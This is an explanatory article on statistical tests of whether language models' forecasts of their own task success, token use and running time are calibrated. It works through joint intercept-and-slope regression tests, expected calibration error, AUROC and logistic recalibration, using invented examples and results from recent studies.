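# Testing whether AI models' forecasts of their own performance are calibrated: regressing outcomes on forecasts

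## What a self-forecast is and what calibration asks of it

A self-forecast is a language model's numerical prediction of its own performance. Given a programming task, for example, a model can output "70%" as its chance of solving the task, or estimate how many tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) the attempt will take. After running the model on the task, we can compare the forecast with what happened. If self-forecasts are reliable, an operator can use them to identify tasks the model is unlikely to solve and send those to a stronger model without first paying for a failed attempt.

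Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) largely introduced this question to research on language models in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They trained models to estimate, before answering a question, their probability of being able to answer it. Separately, they asked models how likely a given answer was to be true. Researchers still ask both questions, though today's models are very different.

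### Forecasts and outcomes

The data consist of one model's self-forecast, F, and outcome, Y, for each task in a list. If the model forecasts whether it will succeed, Y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If it forecasts a quantity, such as the number of tokens it will use, Y is the actual quantity. Most published work is about forecasts of success.

Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, collected data of this kind for tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer terminal. Each model first saw only the task description and stated its probability of success. The researchers then ran 32 independent attempts per task. They print four of the results, for a small model (Qwen3.5-9B) and a much stronger one (GLM-5.2):

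| Task | Model | Forecast F | Successes in 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| mlflow-register | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.18 | 1 |
| mlflow-register | GLM-5.2 | 0.96 | 29 |
| token-auth-websocket | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.88 | 0 |
| token-auth-websocket | GLM-5.2 | 0.88 | 26 |

The last column shows why tasks and attempts need separate names. A model's output is partly random, so the same model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. One attempt gives a Y of 0 or 1, while many attempts give a fraction that estimates the model's success rate on that task. If the true rate is 0.5, the fraction from ten attempts typically misses it by about 0.16, and the fraction from 32 attempts by about 0.09. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) used ten sampled answers per question, so it also calculated the error score that a perfect forecaster would get. That score is above zero because even a perfect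 forecaster cannot predict the chance variation in ten answers.

### Before, during or after the attempt

A self-forecast depends on the information available to the model when it makes the forecast. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) write the forecast as P(success | I), where I is that information, which can be the task description alone, a half-finished attempt, or a finished answer.

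A prospective forecast is made before the attempt. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked each model for its probability of success on 1,140 short Python tasks and had it do each task in response to a separate prompt. They set the hidden reasoning budget to zero for these tasks. Otherwise, a reasoning model could have worked out the whole solution in hidden text before stating its forecast. Kaddour and colleagues used longer tasks, repairs to real software projects, and addressed the same problem by letting the forecasting model read the project's files but not run or change any code.

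Researchers can also ask for a forecast partway through a task. In a second set of software repair tasks, Barkan and colleagues asked for a new forecast after every tool call (each command the model issued), up to a limit of 70 calls. Kaddour and colleagues asked at 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through. A forecast at this stage can help someone decide whether to let the run continue.

A retrospective forecast is made after the model has answered, and it estimates the probability that this particular answer is correct. Suppose a model solves a task on six attempts out of ten. Before an attempt, the best possible forecast is 0.6. Afterwards, the answer is either right or wrong, so a perfect checker would forecast 1 or 0. Forecasting 0.6 for every answer would still be correct on average, but it wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to accept.

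A model can be asked for its forecast and its attempt in separate contexts or in the same conversation. With separate contexts, the stated forecast cannot affect the attempt because it is not in the model's input. In a single conversation, the forecast is part of the input when the model produces its answer, so it could influence the outcome.

### The definition of calibration

Calibration is a condition on forecasts and outcomes together:

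E[Y | F] = F

The left side is the average outcome among all tasks that received the same forecast. Of the tasks with a forecast of 0.7, for example, 70% should succeed, and the success rate should match the forecast at every other value the model states. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) gives this definition for any system that outputs probabilities and traces it to early work on weather forecasts.

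Calibration is a condition on groups of tasks, so one bad forecast doesn't prove that a model is miscalibrated. Qwen3.5-9B forecast a success rate of 0.88 on a task it failed 32 times out of 32, but it could still be calibrated. If a model forecasts 0.88 for each of 25 tasks, always solves 22 of them and never solves the other three, its average success rate is 22/25, or 0.88. The model is calibrated on this group even though its forecast differs from its success rate on every task.

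(It is not in fact calibrated. Suvarna and colleagues found that its forecasts exceeded its success rate by 38 percentage points on average on one benchmark and by 41 on a harder one.)

Those two figures differ because calibration also depends on the tasks. On the harder benchmark, all three models in that study lowered their forecasts, but by less than their success rates fell. A model may well be calibrated on one benchmark and overconfident on another, so anyone who claims that a model is calibrated should say on which tasks.

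### An example with 200 tasks

Suppose a model attempts each of 200 tasks once and forecasts its chance of success on each as either 0.6 or 0.9. The numbers are invented, but overconfidence of this size is realistic.

| Forecast F | Tasks | Successes | Success rate | Success rate minus forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 100 | 40 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 50 | 0.50 | −0.40 |
| All (average 0.75) | 200 | 90 | 0.45 | −0.30 |

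The model solved 45% of the tasks, so its accuracy is 0.45. Calibration does not depend on accuracy. For example, a model that solves 5% of its tasks and forecasts a 0.05 chance of success on each is calibrated.

The mean gap is the average outcome minus the average forecast, here 0.45 − 0.75 = −0.30. A negative value means overconfidence, though many papers subtract in the other order, which makes overconfidence positive. A calibrated model has a mean gap of zero, apart from chance, but a model with a mean gap of zero may not be calibrated, because errors in opposite directions can cancel. For example, if the model forecasts 0.2 for half the tasks and 0.8 for the rest, and succeeds on 50% of each half, the mean gap is zero even though every forecast is off by 0.3 from the success rate.

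### Discrimination and the constant forecaster

Discrimination is how well forecasts rank tasks that succeed above tasks that fail. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen successful task had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failed one, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

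The example has 90 successes and 110 failures, which make 90 × 110 = 9,900 pairs of one success and one failure. The success has the higher forecast in 50 × 60 = 3,000 pairs, and the two forecasts are equal in 40 × 60 + 50 × 50 = 4,900. Ties count as half, so AUROC is (3,000 + 2,450) / 9,900, or about 0.55, barely better than a coin flip.

AUROC depends on the order of the forecasts, not their values. Halving every forecast in the example, to 0.3 and 0.45, changes the model from overconfident to slightly underconfident but leaves AUROC at 0.55. A high AUROC is therefore not evidence of calibration.

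Calibration is not evidence of discrimination either. A model that solves 45% of its tasks and states 0.45 for every one of them satisfies E[Y | F] = F exactly, because all the tasks share one forecast and it equals their success rate. Its AUROC is 0.5, because every solved task has the same forecast as every failed one. A user deciding which tasks to delegate learns only the overall success rate from these forecasts.

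Real forecasts get close to this. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) had models rate tasks on several scales and treated the ratings as estimates of success. Some ratings that one would not expect to predict much, such as how pleasant the task was, had fairly low calibration error because their values lay close to the mean. A model's forecasts can also be nearly constant at the wrong level. When Kaddour and colleagues asked Google's Gemini 3 Pro for forecasts before it attempted the tasks, the forecasts averaged 99%, but the model solved 22% of the tasks. The forecasts had an AUROC of 0.53.

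The constant forecaster is surprisingly hard to beat on some measures. The Brier score is the average of (F − Y)², so lower is better, and it penalises both poor calibration and poor discrimination. On the easier of their two benchmarks, Suvarna and colleagues report a Brier score of 0.21 for GLM-5.2, the best of their three models. GLM-5.2 solved 72.8% of its attempts, so a constant forecast of 0.728 for every task would have scored at most 0.728 × 0.272, or about 0.20. The model's task-by-task forecasts therefore did slightly worse than a single well-chosen number. However, choosing that number requires knowing the model's overall success rate, and GLM-5.2's forecasts were 13 points too high on average.

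### Expected calibration error

Papers on language models most often summarise calibration with the expected calibration error, or ECE. In its ideal form it is the average distance between E[Y | F] and F. With real data a model may state hundreds of different values, each for only a task or two, so researchers sort the forecasts into bins (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on) and calculate

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |average Y in bin b − average F in bin b|

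where n_b is the number of tasks in bin b and n is the total. For the 200 tasks, with the two forecasts in separate bins, this is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.30. Here it equals the size of the mean gap, because the model is overconfident in both bins.

ECE describes reasonably well how far off the forecasts are, but it does not by itself test whether a model is calibrated, and it can overstate or understate miscalibration.

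Binning can make the measured expected calibration error (ECE) too low. Suppose tasks with a forecast of 0.6 succeed 90% of the time, and an equal number of tasks with a forecast of 0.9 succeed 60% of the time. With one bin for each forecast value, ECE is 0.30. With a single bin from 0.5 to 1, the average forecast and the average outcome are both 0.75, so ECE is zero. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves that the binned error can never exceed the true error, and gives a case where the true error is 0.5 and the binned error is close to zero.

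That result assumes unlimited data. With a finite list of tasks, the estimate can also be too high, because chance alone moves each bin's success rate away from its forecast, and ECE counts deviations in either direction as error. Chatterjee and Barber calculate the size of this effect for a version of ECE that squares the deviations. For a perfectly calibrated model whose forecasts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the expected squared ECE with K equal bins and n tasks is roughly K / (6n). With ten bins and 200 tasks, that is 0.0083, and its square root is 0.09, so the model would typically appear to be off by about nine percentage points.

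An ECE of 0.09 might then come from a perfectly calibrated model or a moderately calibrated one. Telling them apart requires knowing how large a deviation chance would produce if the model were calibrated. A statistical test provides this, and the simplest tests of calibration use a regression.

### Three ideas from statistics

A regression line summarises how one quantity changes with another. Here, each task is a point, with its forecast F on the horizontal axis and its outcome Y on the vertical axis. The regression line is the straight line Y = alpha + beta F that minimises the sum of the squared vertical distances to the points. The intercept, alpha, is the height of the line at F = 0. The slope, beta, is how much the average outcome rises when the forecast rises by 1. A line can be fitted even though each outcome is either 0 or 1, because the line tracks their average. For a calibrated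 model, the average outcome at each forecast equals the forecast, so the true line is the diagonal, with intercept 0 and slope 1.

A standard error measures how much an estimate would vary if the study were repeated with new tasks. In the example, 40 of the 100 tasks with a forecast of 0.6 succeeded. The standard error of that share is √(0.4 × 0.6 / 100), or about 0.05. The true value lies within roughly two standard errors of the estimate in about 95% of studies. Here that range is 0.30 to 0.50, so a true rate of 0.6 is implausible. If the model had solved 4 of 10 tasks instead, the standard error would be about 0.15, and a true rate of 0.6 would be plausible. The standard errors of intercepts and slopes shrink with more tasks in the same way.

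A joint hypothesis combines two or more claims and is false if any of them is false. Calibration implies the joint hypothesis that the intercept is 0 and the slope is 1. Testing the two claims separately can miss obvious miscalibration. Suppose a model's forecasts all lie between 0.74 and 0.76, and it solves 45% of 200 tasks. The forecasts span such a narrow range that the standard errors of the slope and the intercept (the line's height at F = 0) are both huge. An intercept of 0 is therefore plausible on its own, and so is a slope of 1. But a line with both values would pass through 0.75 at a forecast of 0.75, where the fitted line is near 0.45, so the joint test rejects the combination.

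## Regressing outcomes on forecasts: the joint test of intercept and slope

The economists Jacob Mincer and Victor Zarnowitz introduced this joint test in 1969, in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*. They regressed outcomes on forecasts and checked whether the fitted line had intercept 0 and slope 1. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (Dimitriadis and Puke, 2026) describes it as the test economists most often use for calibration, which they tend to call rationality, optimality or efficiency. They use those names because if the line has a different intercept or slope, anyone can improve the forecasts by replacing them with the line's values, so the forecaster was not making full use of its own information.

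Nothing in the method is specific to economics. With self-forecasts, each task simply takes the place of a quarter or a year.

### How to run the test

The test has four steps:

1. Fit the line Y = alpha + beta F + error by least squares.
2. Estimate V, the covariance matrix of the two estimates. This is a 2 × 2 table with the squared standard errors of alpha and beta on its diagonal and their covariance in the other two cells. The covariance measures how the two estimates would move together if someone repeated the study with new tasks.
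3. Calculate the Wald statistic, W = (alpha, beta − 1) V⁻¹ (alpha, beta − 1)ᵀ.
4. Compare W with a chi-squared distribution with 2 degrees of freedom.

W is the squared distance between the fitted line and the diagonal, in units of standard errors and adjusted for the correlation between the two estimates. If a model is calibrated and the list of tasks is reasonably long, W approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with 2 degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of the sum of the squares of two independent standard normal variables. W then exceeds 5.99 in about 5% of studies. With 2 degrees of freedom, the p-value is exp(−W/2).

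V should be a robust estimate. The ordinary textbook formula assumes that outcomes scatter equally around the line at every forecast, and successes and failures don't do that. The variance of a 0/1 outcome is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for tasks the model solves half the time and 0.09 for tasks it solves 90% of the time. The robust formula uses each task's own squared residual:

V = (Σ x xᵀ)⁻¹ (Σ e² x xᵀ) (Σ x xᵀ)⁻¹

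Here x is the pair (1, F) for a task, e is the task's vertical distance from the fitted line, and the sums run over tasks. Standard statistical software has an option to calculate this. The formula still assumes that tasks are independent, but clustered standard errors relax this assumption.

Subtracting F from both sides of the regression gives an equivalent version:

Y − F = alpha + (beta − 1) F + error

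The left side is now the forecast error, and calibration implies that both coefficients are 0. W is unchanged. This version makes it easier to see why the test works. If a model's forecast helps to predict the model's own error, the model is not calibrated.

### The 200 tasks

In the example from the previous section, the model solved 40 of the 100 tasks with a forecast of 0.6 and 50 of the 100 tasks with a forecast of 0.9. There are only two forecast values, so the line passes exactly through both success rates:

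beta = (0.50 − 0.40) / (0.9 − 0.6) = 1/3

alpha = 0.40 − 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.20

The sampling variances of the two success rates are 0.4 × 0.6 / 100 = 0.0024 and 0.5 × 0.5 / 100 = 0.0025. The standard error of the slope is therefore √(0.0024 + 0.0025) / 0.3, or about 0.23. The intercept is 3 times the lower success rate minus 2 times the higher one, so its standard error is √(9 × 0.0024 + 4 × 0.0025), or about 0.18. The covariance of the two estimates is −0.041, so their correlation is −0.98.

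Putting these into the formula gives W = 80.7, well above the critical value of 5.99, so a calibrated model would be very unlikely to produce gaps this large by chance. Because this example has only two forecast values, we can check W by squaring the gap at each forecast, dividing by the gap's variance, and adding the results: 0.20² / 0.0024 + 0.40² / 0.0025 = 16.7 + 64 = 80.7.

In the error version, the fitted line is 0.20 − 0.67 F. It gives −0.20 at a forecast of 0.6 and −0.40 at 0.9, the same gaps as before.

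### Why two separate tests mislead

Testing each coefficient separately, as many people would, gives much weaker evidence of miscalibration than the joint test's W of 81. The intercept of 0.20 is 1.1 standard errors from 0, so it is not significantly different from 0. The slope is significantly below 1, by 2.9 standard errors.

If the success rates stay the same but there are only 30 tasks at each forecast, the model solves 12 of 30 and 15 of 30, and neither separate test detects the problem. The intercept is now 0.6 standard errors from 0 and the slope is 1.6 standard errors from 1. The joint test still detects it, with a W of 24.2 and a p-value of about 0.000006.

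As in the earlier example with forecasts between 0.74 and 0.76, an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 are each plausible alone but not together. Any line that fits the data well passes near their centre, so a steeper line has a lower intercept. A slope of 1 fits the 60 tasks only if the intercept is around −0.30, and an intercept of 0 fits them only if the slope is around 0.6.

The role of the correlation is easier to see with W in a different form. Write t₁ for alpha divided by its standard error, t₂ for beta − 1 divided by its standard error, and r for the correlation between the two estimates:

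W = (t₁² + t₂² − 2 r t₁ t₂) / (1 − r²)

For the 200 tasks, r² is 0.961, so the denominator is 0.039, and dividing the numerator of 3.1 by it gives a W of 81. If the intercept and slope estimates were uncorrelated, W would be the sum of the two squared t-values, 9.4.

Subtracting the average forecast, 0.75, from each forecast makes the separate coefficients easier to interpret. Regressing Y − F on F − 0.75 leaves the slope coefficient at −0.67, but the intercept becomes −0.30, the mean of Y − F, and the correlation between the two estimates almost disappears.

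The joint test can also be more lenient than separate tests. If the mean gap is exactly 0 and the slope is 2.1 standard errors from 1, a separate test of the slope rejects calibration at the 5% level, but the joint test does not, because W is only about 4.4. However, anyone who runs two separate tests at the 5% level and rejects calibration when either one does will wrongly reject calibrated models more than 5% of the time.

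### What each combination of intercept and slope means

Once the test based on W rejects calibration, the intercept and slope show how the forecasts are miscalibrated. The regression lines below are invented, and the three middle columns give the success rate each line implies at three forecast values.

| Intercept, slope | F = 0.2 | F = 0.5 | F = 0.8 | Problem with the forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
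| 0, 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | None on this test |
| −0.15, 1 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.65 | All too high by 15 points |
| 0.25, 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.65 | Too extreme: low ones too low, high ones too high |
| 0.05, 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.45 | Too extreme, and too high throughout this range |
| −0.25, 1.5 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 | Too close to the middle |
| 0.50, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Unrelated to success |

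A negative slope is also possible, and it means that the model succeeds less often on the tasks where it is more confident.

The intercept measures overconfidence only when the slope is 1. In the 200-task example, the intercept is positive, which would indicate underconfidence if the slope were 1, but every forecast is too high. The intercept is the fitted line's value at a forecast of 0, and the model made no forecasts near 0.

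The point where the fitted line crosses the diagonal, F = alpha / (1 − beta), is more informative. When the slope is below 1, forecasts above that point are too high and forecasts below it are too low. For the 200 tasks, the crossing is at 0.20 / 0.67 = 0.3, well below both of the model's forecasts.

The line also gives a correction for the forecasts. Replacing each F with alpha + beta F turns 0.6 into 0.4 and 0.9 into 0.5, which match the success rates. The correction may not hold on new tasks, because calibration depends on the tasks.

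### Testing the mean gap alone

K. Holden and D. A. Peel pointed out in 1990 that the joint test asks for more than unbiasedness. A forecaster is unbiased if its errors average to zero, and this can happen without an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. The fitted line implies

mean gap = alpha + (beta − 1) × average F

which is 0 whenever alpha equals (1 − beta) times the average forecast. To test unbiasedness alone, they regressed the error Y − F on a constant and nothing else. The estimated constant is the mean gap, and a t-test checks whether it is 0.

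For the 200 tasks, the mean gap is −0.30 with a standard error of 0.036, so t is −8.4. The square of t is about 71, compared with 81 for the joint test, so most of the evidence that this model is miscalibrated comes from its overall overconfidence and only a little from the slope.

Which test to use depends on the purpose. An operator who sets a budget for a batch of a thousand tasks needs the total to be right, so testing the mean gap is enough. An operator who uses the forecasts to decide which tasks to delegate needs them to be right at each forecast level, and a small mean gap can hide large errors at individual levels. The earlier model that forecast 0.2 for half its tasks and 0.8 for the rest, but solved half of each group, would pass the Holden-Peel test but fail the joint test. With 100 tasks in each group, its fitted line has intercept 0.5 and slope 0, and W is 72.

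Earlier studies had mostly found the Bank of Korea's inflation forecasts to be unbiased. Seong and Lee (2025), in *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?*, extended the Holden-Peel test by separating periods when inflation was below the bank's target from periods when it was above. At horizons of one and three quarters, the forecasts tended to be too high when inflation was below target and too low when it was above. Errors like these partly cancel when averaged together. A language model that is overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones would produce the same pattern, which can be detected by estimating a separate mean gap for each kind of task.

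### A straight line can miss a curve

The joint test checks only the best straight line, so a model can pass it without being calibrated.

Suppose a model makes forecasts of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on 100 tasks each, and solves 30, 30 and 90 of them. The least-squares line has an intercept of exactly 0 and a slope of exactly 1, so W is 0. But none of the three success rates matches its forecast, and the model solves only 30% of the tasks with a forecast of 0.5.

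Adding a squared term to the regression reveals this. The regression becomes Y = alpha + beta F + gamma F² + error, and the joint hypothesis is that alpha is 0, beta is 1 and gamma is 0. The Wald test of this hypothesis has 3 degrees of freedom and a critical value of 7.81. In the example, the estimate of gamma is 3.3 with a standard error of 0.6, and the Wald statistic is 34.9.

The squared term can only represent a single bend. Isotonic regression is more flexible because it fits the curve closest to the outcomes among all curves that never fall as the forecast rises. Dimitriadis and Puke note that it has become popular for recalibrating forecasts, but that it tends to overfit and its behaviour in large samples remains unclear. This is partly why they chose a straight line for their own tests. A sensible compromise is to plot the isotonic curve next to the straight line and use the regression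 with the squared term for the formal test.

### Forecasts of tokens and time: mean or median?

Another limit of the regression, which matters for numerical self-forecasts, is that it checks whether a forecast equals the mean outcome. This is not a problem for success and failure, because the mean of a 0/1 outcome is the probability of success. But a question such as "how many tokens will you need?" could be about the mean or the median, and the mean is well above the median when a few attempts run very long.

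A common model for such quantities is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the outcome is normal with standard deviation sigma. Its mean is exp(sigma²/2) times its median, or 1.65 times if sigma is 1. A forecaster who states the exact median for every task then has E[Y | F] = 1.65 F, so the true regression line has intercept 0 and slope 1.65. With enough tasks, the joint test rejects the hypothesis of intercept 0 and slope 1, even though every stated median is correct.

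Two studies suggest that sigma is about 0.3 in practice. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), Smékal ran Kimi K3 on five software tasks, with 15 repeats for each combination of task description and reasoning effort. Cost varied between repeats by a typical factor of 1.34, which corresponds to a sigma of 0.29 and a slope of only 1.04 for the perfect median forecaster. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), Bai, Huang and colleagues ran eight models four times on each of 500 software tasks. The most expensive of the four runs cost on average about twice as much as the cheapest, which also implies a sigma of about 0.3 if costs are lognormal.

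But that is the variation between runs of one task, and a forecaster who has never run the task faces more uncertainty. When Smékal predicted a task's cost from four other tasks, the median error was 161%. A single trial run, which cost 11 cents, cut the error to 36%. A sigma near 1 is therefore quite plausible for a forecast based only on a task description.

The simplest remedy is to tell the model which quantity to forecast. If the forecasts are medians, median regression can replace least squares. It fits a line with half of the outcomes above it and half below. The hypothesis is again that the intercept is 0 and the slope is 1. Dimitriadis and Puke describe this as the natural extension of the Mincer-Zarnowitz test, and it works for other quantiles too.

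Another option is to take logarithms of both variables:

log Y = alpha + beta log F + error

If outcomes are lognormal and we regress log outcomes on log forecasts, a perfect forecaster of the median gets an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. A perfect forecaster of the mean also gets a slope of 1, but an intercept of −sigma²/2, which is −0.5 if sigma is 1. When the slope is 1, exp(alpha) is the typical ratio of outcome to forecast, so a model that always forecasts three times the outcome has an intercept of about −1.1.

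Logarithms also keep the largest tasks from dominating the fit. Smékal found that the dollar variation between repeats grew almost in proportion to average cost. Bai and colleagues' tasks differed by up to about 7 million tokens, and the few tasks that used the most tokens would largely determine the line in a regression on raw token counts.

### Agents that forecast their own running time

In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) come closest to a Mincer-Zarnowitz regression on numerical self-forecasts. They asked three agents how many minutes each of 222 tasks would take, then measured how long each agent took in a separate session without a time limit. The tasks came from 18 benchmarks and ranged from exam questions to software projects and automated research.

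| Agent | Forecasts that were too high | Typical factor by which forecasts missed | Average ratio of forecast to running time | Slope of log forecast on log running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 3.8 | about 3 | 0.89 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 2.9 | 1.4 | 1.12 |
| Fable 5.1 | 63% | 2.6 | 1.3 | 0.89 |

(The average ratio is a geometric mean, which is the right average for ratios.)

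Ofengenden and Andriushchenko regressed forecasts on running times, which is the reverse of the regression needed to test calibration, so their slopes close to 1 do not establish that the forecasts are calibrated. Their regression describes what the agent forecast for tasks that took, for example, 30 minutes. Calibration concerns how long the agent took on tasks it forecast would take 30 minutes, which is what a user with a forecast needs to know.

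The two slopes multiply to r², the squared correlation between log forecasts and log running times. If the outcome-on-forecast slope is 1, as calibration requires, the reverse slope is r², which is below 1 unless the forecasts are perfect. If r were 0.7, a reverse slope of 0.89 would mean an outcome-on-forecast slope of 0.49 / 0.89 = 0.55. The agents' forecasts would then be too extreme, even though the reverse slope is close to 1.

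A low reverse slope can be equally misleading. In a preliminary study, the same researchers had two earlier models forecast, in the first line of their output, how long they would take to rebuild a program from scratch. Both forecast roughly an hour and a half for most programs. Opus 4.8 had a reverse slope of 0.24, but its forecasts averaged 99 minutes and its running times averaged 85. A calibrated forecaster whose correlation is 0.49 would also have a reverse slope of 0.24, so the low slope means that the forecasts varied little with the task, not that they were miscalibrated. GPT-5.5 forecast 72 minutes on average and took 17.5, so its forecasts were clearly miscalibrated whatever the slope.

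Ofengenden and Andriushchenko warn that inaccurate forecasts can have a slope of 1, for example when every forecast is double the true time.

Their published numbers are enough for a rough version of the Holden-Peel test on the log scale. If the log errors are approximately normal, the typical misses in the table imply a standard deviation of 1.2 to 1.3 for each agent. With about 220 tasks, the standard error of the average log error is then between 0.08 and 0.09. The average log errors are about 1.1 for Sol, 0.34 for Astra and 0.26 for Fable. All are more than three standard errors from 0, so all three sets of forecasts are too high as forecasts of the median.

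If the agents were forecasting the mean, however, their forecasts might not all be overestimates. With a log standard deviation of 1.2, the mean is about twice the median, so an agent that correctly forecast its mean running time would have an average ratio of about 2 in the table. Sol's ratio is higher than this, and Astra's and Fable's are lower. The prompt was only "How long will it take you to complete this task", which doesn't specify a mean or a median. Sol overestimates under either reading, but Astra and Fable do so only if their forecasts are taken as medians.

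### Agents that forecast their own token use

Token forecasts tend to err in the opposite direction. Bai and colleagues asked each of their eight models to predict its token use on the 500 tasks, three times per task. They let the models inspect the code and run preliminary commands first, and told them to break the work into stages and estimate input and output tokens separately. All eight models underestimated their token use. The underestimation was worst for input tokens, which include everything an agent rereads at each step, and the forecasts stayed low even as the true totals rose into the millions.

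Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, found the same bias with a different design. They had five models work through puzzles, searches, software repairs and a simulated warehouse business with no budget limit. They then replayed each attempt to the model turn by turn and asked how much more it would need, in tokens for some tasks and in money, time or storage space for the warehouse. Each answer was either a range or a statement that the task was impossible. Underestimates outnumbered overestimates in all 20 combinations of model and environment.

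This result holds whether the forecasts are read as means or as medians. If outcomes exceed the forecasts more than half the time, the forecasts are on balance below the median, and for costs with a long upper tail, the mean is higher still.

It isn't obvious why models overestimate running times and underestimate token counts. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, suggests that models give human-scale durations for work they finish in seconds. That can't be the whole explanation, because in another preliminary experiment by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, Fable 5 estimated about four times longer for a skilled professional than for itself, and Sol about three times longer. Token totals depend heavily on how often an agent rereads its growing context, and a model may not count this repeated input when it adds up the stages of a task. No study here tests that explanation for the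 token counts directly.

### What correlation leaves out

Several of these studies summarise the forecasts with a correlation, which is poorly suited to detecting errors of this kind. Adding a constant to every forecast, or multiplying every forecast by the same positive number, doesn't change the correlation.

Garikaparthi asked four models for their own completion times, in seconds, on 68 short tasks. The models are old by now, but the results show clearly how correlation and level come apart:

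| Model | Median ratio of forecast to actual time | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.11 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 3.60 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| OLMo3-7B | 0.55 | −0.06 |

GPT-5's forecasts have the highest correlation with the true durations, but their overall level is by far the least accurate. If every forecast had been exactly 6.11 times the true duration, the correlation would have been 1, but regressing outcomes on forecasts would have given a slope of 0.16. Qwen3-8B's forecasts are closest to the right level, but their correlation with the true durations is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

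The slope and the correlation are connected by

beta = r × SD(Y) / SD(F)

where SD is the standard deviation. The highest correlation that Bai and colleagues report is 0.39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's forecasts of output tokens. For input tokens the highest is 0.38, from Kimi K2. If Kimi K2's true input counts varied as much as its forecasts, its slope would be 0.38 and its forecasts would be too extreme. If the true counts varied five times as much, the slope would be 1.9 and the forecasts would be too compressed. These faults need opposite corrections, and the correlation is the same in both cases. The compressed forecasts that the researchers describe suggest that the second is closer to the truth.

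Average error is more informative than correlation when there is a baseline to compare it with. Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *TokenCast*, built a statistical predictor of token use and compared it with agents' self-forecasts. On software repairs by GPT-5.4, the self-forecasts made before starting missed by 152,000 tokens on average, against 144,000 for the statistical predictor. Once the work was under way, they missed by 126,000 tokens, against 80,000. Across four points in the process, the agent's error averaged 94% of the error from always forecasting the median of past tasks. A low absolute error doesn't establish that forecasts are calibrated for the mean, since the forecast that minimises absolute error is the median.

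Checking ranges doesn't require regression, because a 90% range should contain the outcome 90% of the time. In experiments by Ouyang and colleagues, agents stated 90% ranges for the token count before starting a task, and these contained the true count only 52.7% of the time. Lin and colleagues found that on successful attempts, models' ranges contained the true remaining budget between 0% and 50% of the time, depending on the model and environment.

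Language models' forecasts about other models can also be too high or too low on average. In *How Long Will My Language Model Run?*, Molakalapalli, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict how long other models' jobs would take on specified hardware. Without examples, two open-weight models underestimated the time to generate text by 90% and 99% on average. Giving Claude Opus 5.5 five examples with known running times reduced its average error by 65% on one type of training job but made its forecasts worse on another. An operator who has a model's past forecasts and their outcomes can try a similar correction without changing the prompt, by fitting the regression and replacing each new forecast with the value on the fitted line.

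## Success or failure as the outcome: logistic recalibration and rival tests

A straight line is awkward for describing a probability because it can go below 0 or above 1. For example, the line in the earlier table with intercept −0.25 and slope 1.5 implies a success rate of 1.10 at a forecast of 0.9. When outcomes are successes and failures, statisticians usually fit a logistic regression instead, whose fitted values always lie between 0 and 1.

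Much of the literature on the logistic version comes from medicine, where doctors use predicted risks to make decisions about patients. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) argue in *Calibration* that medical researchers pay too little attention to calibration, and that poorly calibrated predictions can mislead doctors making those decisions.

### Cox's regression on the log-odds

The statistician David Cox proposed the logistic version in 1958. His model is

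logit P(Y = 1) = a + b logit(F)

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)) is the log-odds of p. A forecast of 0.9 has odds of 9, meaning nine successes for every failure, and log-odds of 2.20. A forecast of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, and a forecast of 0.1 has log-odds of −2.20.

The model is easier to read in terms of odds:

odds of success = eᵃ × (odds in the forecast)ᵇ

For a calibrated model, a is 0 and b is 1, so the forecast odds equal the true odds. If a is 0 and b is 0.5, forecast odds of 9 correspond to true odds of 3, so tasks with a forecast of 0.9 succeed 75% of the time. *Validation of clinical prediction models* (Stevens and Poppe, 2019) notes that Cox called b a measure of "spread". Forecasts vary too much if b is below 1 and too little if it is above 1.

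The usual test of a = 0 and b = 1 compares two log-likelihoods. A log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that a set of forecasts gives to the outcomes that occurred.

1. Calculate the log-likelihood of the outcomes using the forecasts as stated, Σ [Y ln F + (1 − Y) ln(1 − F)].
2. Find the a and b that make the log-likelihood as high as possible, and record that maximum.
3. Double the difference between the two log-likelihoods. This is the likelihood-ratio statistic.
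4. Compare it with a chi-squared distribution with 2 degrees of freedom, as in the linear joint test. The 5% critical value is again 5.99.

In the 200-task example (40% success at a forecast of 0.6 and 50% at 0.9), the fit gives b = 0.23 (standard error 0.16) and a = −0.50 (standard error 0.25). The log-likelihood is −195.8 for the forecasts as stated and −136.6 for the fitted model, so the likelihood-ratio statistic is 118.4. A calibrated model would essentially never produce a value this large.

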